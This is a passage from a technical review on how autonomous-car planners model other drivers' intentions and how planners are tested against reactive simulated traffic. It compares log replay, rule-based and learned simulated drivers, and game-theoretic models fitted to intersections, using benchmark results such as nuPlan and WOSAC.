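The error arises even if the network predicts one step at a time. In the recordings, people mostly merge in front of cooperative drivers, so a merge is evidence that the driver behind is cooperative. When a planner forces the merge in a simulated future, the network still treats it as evidence, and the implied chance that the driver is cooperative rises from 50% to 90%, although the car has learned nothing about the driver. Seff and colleagues list "self-delusions due to unobserved confounders" among the theoretical limits of their model, and report that these don't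 prevent strong forecasting in practice. But forecasting benchmarks can't reveal this error, because the cars in them make the same choices as the people in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier surveys of driver models did not address whether models stay valid under such interventions.

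Naming the hidden variable makes this mistake easier to avoid. In a POMDP, the car's decision to merge can change the driver's intention through the transition model, but only the driver's later behaviour is evidence about the driver. Engineers can also check a named intention against events and connect it to an indicator or a wave. But someone has to choose which intentions to include. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, makes a separate forecast for each of six predefined motivations, so a driver with any other motivation would have to fit one of those six.

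The two approaches can work together if a large network predicts motion separately for each named intention and a planner maintains the belief over those intentions. The network would still need examples of each intention, including those of drivers whom others usually avoid. In the merge recordings, only 20 of the 200 merges are in front of an uncooperative driver, the kind of driver an autonomous car most needs to predict correctly.

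## Testing planners against drivers who react

Researchers often test planners on the same kind of recordings they use to learn driver models. In an open-loop test, software compares the path the planner proposes with the path a human took, and the planner never drives. *CriticalScenes* (2026) notes that scores from these tests can't capture the feedback between a planner's actions and the scene around it.

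In log replay, the planner drives its own car through the recorded scene while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan simulator, counts this as closed-loop because the planner's decisions affect where its car goes next. But those decisions don't affect anyone else's movements, so replay is not a closed-loop test of interaction.

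### How replay misjudges a merge

Suppose in one recording of the merge, the car in the ending lane drops back and the human drives on at 20 m/s. In the test, a new planner controls that car and instead merges 20 metres ahead of the human at 18 m/s. A real driver could match that speed by braking at 0.5 m/s² for four seconds, and the gap would shrink by only 4 metres. The recorded driver keeps going at 20 m/s and hits the car after ten seconds, so the test counts a sound manoeuvre as a crash.

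In another recording, a human driver slows down early for a car that has been indicating for some time. If a planner takes that car's place and cuts across at the last moment without indicating, it still gets a safe gap, because the recorded driver brakes regardless of what the planner does. A real driver might have kept going without the warning, so this time the test counts a dangerous manoeuvre as a success.

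*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay by giving the autonomous car a new path in 2,636 nuPlan scenes and leaving everyone else on their recorded paths. At least one vehicle collided with the car in 83.46% of the scenes. The new paths were chosen to force others to react, so this rate doesn't represent ordinary driving. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a planner among replayed traffic on the Test14-hard scenes and found a collision rate of only 1.53%. That planner had learned from recorded driving, so it probably stayed close to what the human had done. Replay is least reliable for a planner that negotiates differently from the recorded driver.

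### From simple rules to public roads

The alternatives below are roughly in order of realism.

| Test | What it can show about intentions | What it can show about signals |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based simulated drivers | How the planner copes with intentions that a designer wrote into the rules | Only responses that a designer wrote into the rules |
| Learned simulated drivers | How the planner copes with reactions like those in recordings | Mostly responses to motion |
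| People in driving simulators | Real changes of mind, which researchers can ask about | Whether people understood, though nobody is in danger |
| Closed tracks | The same, with real braking and real sensors | Whether people notice a signal at real distances |
| Public roads | Natural behaviour, usually without knowing what the driver meant | Natural responses, usually without a comparison |

Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators typically move other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded driving. The reactive drivers in nuPlan start at their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model. They respond only to the vehicle ahead, so they react late to one coming from the side. The planner that Peng and colleagues tested had a collision rate of 2.33% among these drivers, higher than in replay.

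Scenes can also be too easy to test interaction. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple planner could largely solve Val14, nuPlan's most widely used benchmark. The planner follows its lane and checks 15 options for collisions, and it beat several learned planners. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner without cameras scored 32.2% on a benchmark of mostly straight routes, compared with 36.4% for a camera-based one.

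The track tests described earlier consisted mostly of a few staged encounters, and the autonomous car was often given the other car's exact position. Drivers on public roads aren't taking part in an experiment, but engineers can't repeat an encounter or safely test a bold merge on them. Public roads also produce situations nobody thought to simulate, such as the traffic break on Interstate 280.

### Realistic drivers who react poorly

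The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a popular benchmark for learned drivers, scores how realistically a network continues a recorded scene. The score measures how well features of the simulated driving match the recorded statistics. The network controls every vehicle, including the autonomous car, so it can coordinate them in ways that separate drivers can't.

Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which the autonomous car follows a path the network doesn't control. The table gives the average number of simulated drivers per scene who caused a collision with the car.

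| Simulated drivers | Network controls every vehicle | Autonomous car follows its own path |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| MTR | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SMART (WOSAC winner, 2024) | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok (WOSAC winner, 2025) | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The learned drivers reacted much better than replay, but the two WOSAC winners caused more than ten times as many collisions once they no longer controlled the autonomous car. Some of that increase comes from the deliberately awkward paths. MTR matched the recordings much less closely than the winners did, yet it avoided the car almost as well, so a high realism score doesn't guarantee good reactions.

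The test can check only whether a reaction is safe, legal and physically possible, because there is no record of how the real drivers would have responded to the new paths. A simulated driver who gives way far too readily could still do well. The autonomous car also follows a fixed path, so it and the simulated driver can't negotiate.

Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's rule-based drivers with learned ones. The learned drivers' times to collision matched the recordings more closely, with a divergence of 0.015 compared with 0.062 for the Intelligent Driver Model, where 0 is a perfect match. The learned model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car, and the rest follow the recording.

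### When the simulator shares the planner's assumptions

Many planners in this field have been tested only by circular evaluation, against simulated drivers that follow the planner's own driver model. Suppose a planner assumes a 10% chance per step that a driver changes their mind, and the simulator changes drivers' minds at the same rate. A good result shows that the tracking and planning software works as designed. The result would be the same if real drivers changed their minds half as often or for entirely different reasons, because no real driver took part. Tests of signals can have the same problem. Hsu and colleagues, for example, programmed their simulated pedestrian to understand a headlight flash.

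Testing a planner against several kinds of driver can expose the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues did this in 1,000 scenes selected from Waymo's recordings for their intense interaction. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 points for comfort and keeping to its lane. The "self-play" planner learned by trial and error in traffic among copies of itself.

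| Planner | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following with collision checks | 23.99 | 29.06 | 30.43 | 20.60 |
| SMART | 27.72 | 33.29 | 36.20 | 37.65 |
| Self-play | 46.69 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 38.81 |
| Lane following, with self-play as backup | 48.49 | 59.37 | 54.09 | 41.66 |

The self-play planner scored about 13 points lower among Intelligent Driver Model drivers than among copies of itself. The first two planners lost five or six points from the same change, so more than half of the self-play planner's loss probably came from adapting to its training partners.

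SMART, which learned to imitate recorded driving, did best when the other cars replayed a recording. It came within about a point of the self-play planner, which had led it by 19 points among Intelligent Driver Model drivers. Replay may also have penalised the more assertive planners unfairly. Any collision ends a run, so the car fails to reach its goal even if a recorded driver hits it from behind.

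The lane-following planner can't change lanes at all, so not all the low scores here reflect poor interaction. None of the planners in the table keeps an explicit belief about other drivers' intentions, so the benchmark hasn't yet tested whether such a belief helps.

### Games fitted to real intersections

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, built simulated drivers who anticipate one another and fitted them to real traffic. In a differential game, each player chooses a continuous motion instead of a single move such as "yield". Each driver minimises

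cost = (distance from the goal at the end) + ∫ (speed error + lane error + effort + short gaps + predicted conflicts + contact) dt

in slightly simplified form. The software looks for an equilibrium between the drivers' plans, as Naidja and colleagues' planner does. Nobody tells the drivers who should go first, so the order emerges from the solution.

The researchers fitted ten numbers for each vehicle: a preferred speed, eight cost-function weights and a delay in perceiving others. The data came from 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. For each vehicle, the software tried different values, solved the game again and compared the simulated positions with the recorded ones.

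The fitted vehicles were 1.00 metre from their recorded positions on average. SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, reached 1.46 metres after the same kind of fitting. But the fitting gives the model each vehicle's final position and arrival time. Khakpour and colleagues also predicted 96 other vehicles from their starting states and routes alone, using average values for similar vehicles. The errors over about eight seconds were much larger:

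| Model | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Game | 7.42 m |
| Same drivers, each assuming that others won't react | 7.79 m |
| Same drivers, minimising their combined cost | 7.91 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.03 m |
| SUMO | 11.69 m |

About 90% of the game model's squared error lies along the vehicle's path, so the error is mostly in timing. This is partly because the recordings don't include the traffic lights' phases. Timing also decides who goes first, but the model reproduced the order in seven of the eight relevant pairs when it was given where and when each vehicle would finish.

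The second row of the table isolates the benefit of mutual anticipation. In a larger cross-validation, the game's error was lower than that of the version in that row by 0.47 metres for vehicles with someone nearby to interact with, and by 0.07 metres for the rest. This is good evidence that drivers anticipate one another, but the gain is small compared with an error of more than seven metres.

The fit reveals least about close conflicts. The conflict penalty is proportional to

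w · exp(−d²/18)

where d is the predicted distance between two vehicles in metres and w is the weight a driver puts on avoiding conflicts. At 3 metres the exponential is 0.61, but at 9 metres it is only 0.01. The typical predicted distance in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres, so almost any value of w fits them equally well.

The value of w matters a great deal in a tight merge, however. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 conflicts on crossing or merging routes, with the vehicles due to arrive within two seconds of each other. With w at 100, 43% ended in a collision. Raising w to 1,000 reduced this to 12%, and a stiffer penalty near contact, together with smoother steering, eliminated the remaining collisions. These settings were chosen to meet safety and comfort targets, so they don't show how willing real drivers are to give way. A planner may merge successfully in these simulations only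 because the designers made the other drivers accommodating.

The fitted numbers all describe driver traits. The drivers have known destinations and no hidden intention to yield or go first, and they can signal only by moving.

### Waymo's reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how a careful and competent human avoids a collision (Waymo, 2026). Waymo compares its own software's crash avoidance with ReD's, so ReD represents a human driving the autonomous car, whereas the simulated drivers above represent the other drivers on the road. According to IoT World Today's *Waymo Tests AVs Against ‘Superhuman’ Driver* (2022), an earlier model called NIEON avoided 62.5% of a set of simulated crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models whether the person would brake, swerve or do both.

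*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow traffic rules. It then checks how well its current plan would turn out. If the plan looks bad, "surprise" builds up, and at a set threshold the driver chooses a new plan. This delay gives the model humanlike reaction times.

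Waymo says ReD handles uncertainty about other people's intentions. The model by Schumann and colleagues represents this uncertainty as a spread of possible paths, with no separate variable for "yield" or "go first". The simulated driver also assumes the other vehicle won't react to it. Schumann and colleagues left probing and signalling intentions to future work.

The researchers compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one test, a car turned right into the participant's path without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's, although the researchers had not adjusted it for this scenario. They used only each person's first encounter because participants began to anticipate the conflict when it was repeated, which is a problem for any simulator study of natural reactions.

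A later version includes two drivers who react to each other. In *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), both drivers approach an intersection from the same distance. When they relied on motion alone, nearly half of the simulated encounters ended with both cars stopped and neither driver willing to go. Stop signs and a first-come rule reduced this to 20%. The drivers resolved every encounter when they didn't have those rules but could ask what the other intended and signal that they were yielding.

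This supports the idea that explicit signals help when the cars' motion doesn't show who will go first. But the evidence is circular, because both drivers are copies of one model, which assumes that a yielding signal means the same thing to both. Misleading signals could cause collisions because the receiving driver trusted them.

### What the scores leave out

A planner can score well while driving in ways that other drivers find unpleasant. The nuPlan score combines measures such as collisions, comfort and progress. Peng and colleagues add the share of scenes without a major failure and the share in which every core measure is above half its maximum. Distelzweig and colleagues use a score with no term for how long other drivers wait or how hard they have to brake, so a merge that startles the driver behind can score as high as one that the driver expected and accepted.

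These benchmarks also don't check whether the planner's belief about another driver's intention was right, which requires knowing what that driver meant to do. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used language models to control the surrounding road users according to written instructions, and found that leading planners still struggled. A tester could compare the planner's belief with these instructions, although a language model may not follow them as a person would.

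Whether a driver understood a signal is harder to score, because the simulated drivers in these benchmarks have no explicit belief about what the autonomous car will do. In a driving simulator, researchers could pause just after the car begins to slow and ask the participant who will go first. On a track, they could record when the participant sets off. A driver who sets off while the autonomous car could still reach the gap first is relying on it to yield, whereas one who waits until it has stopped may not have understood its early braking.
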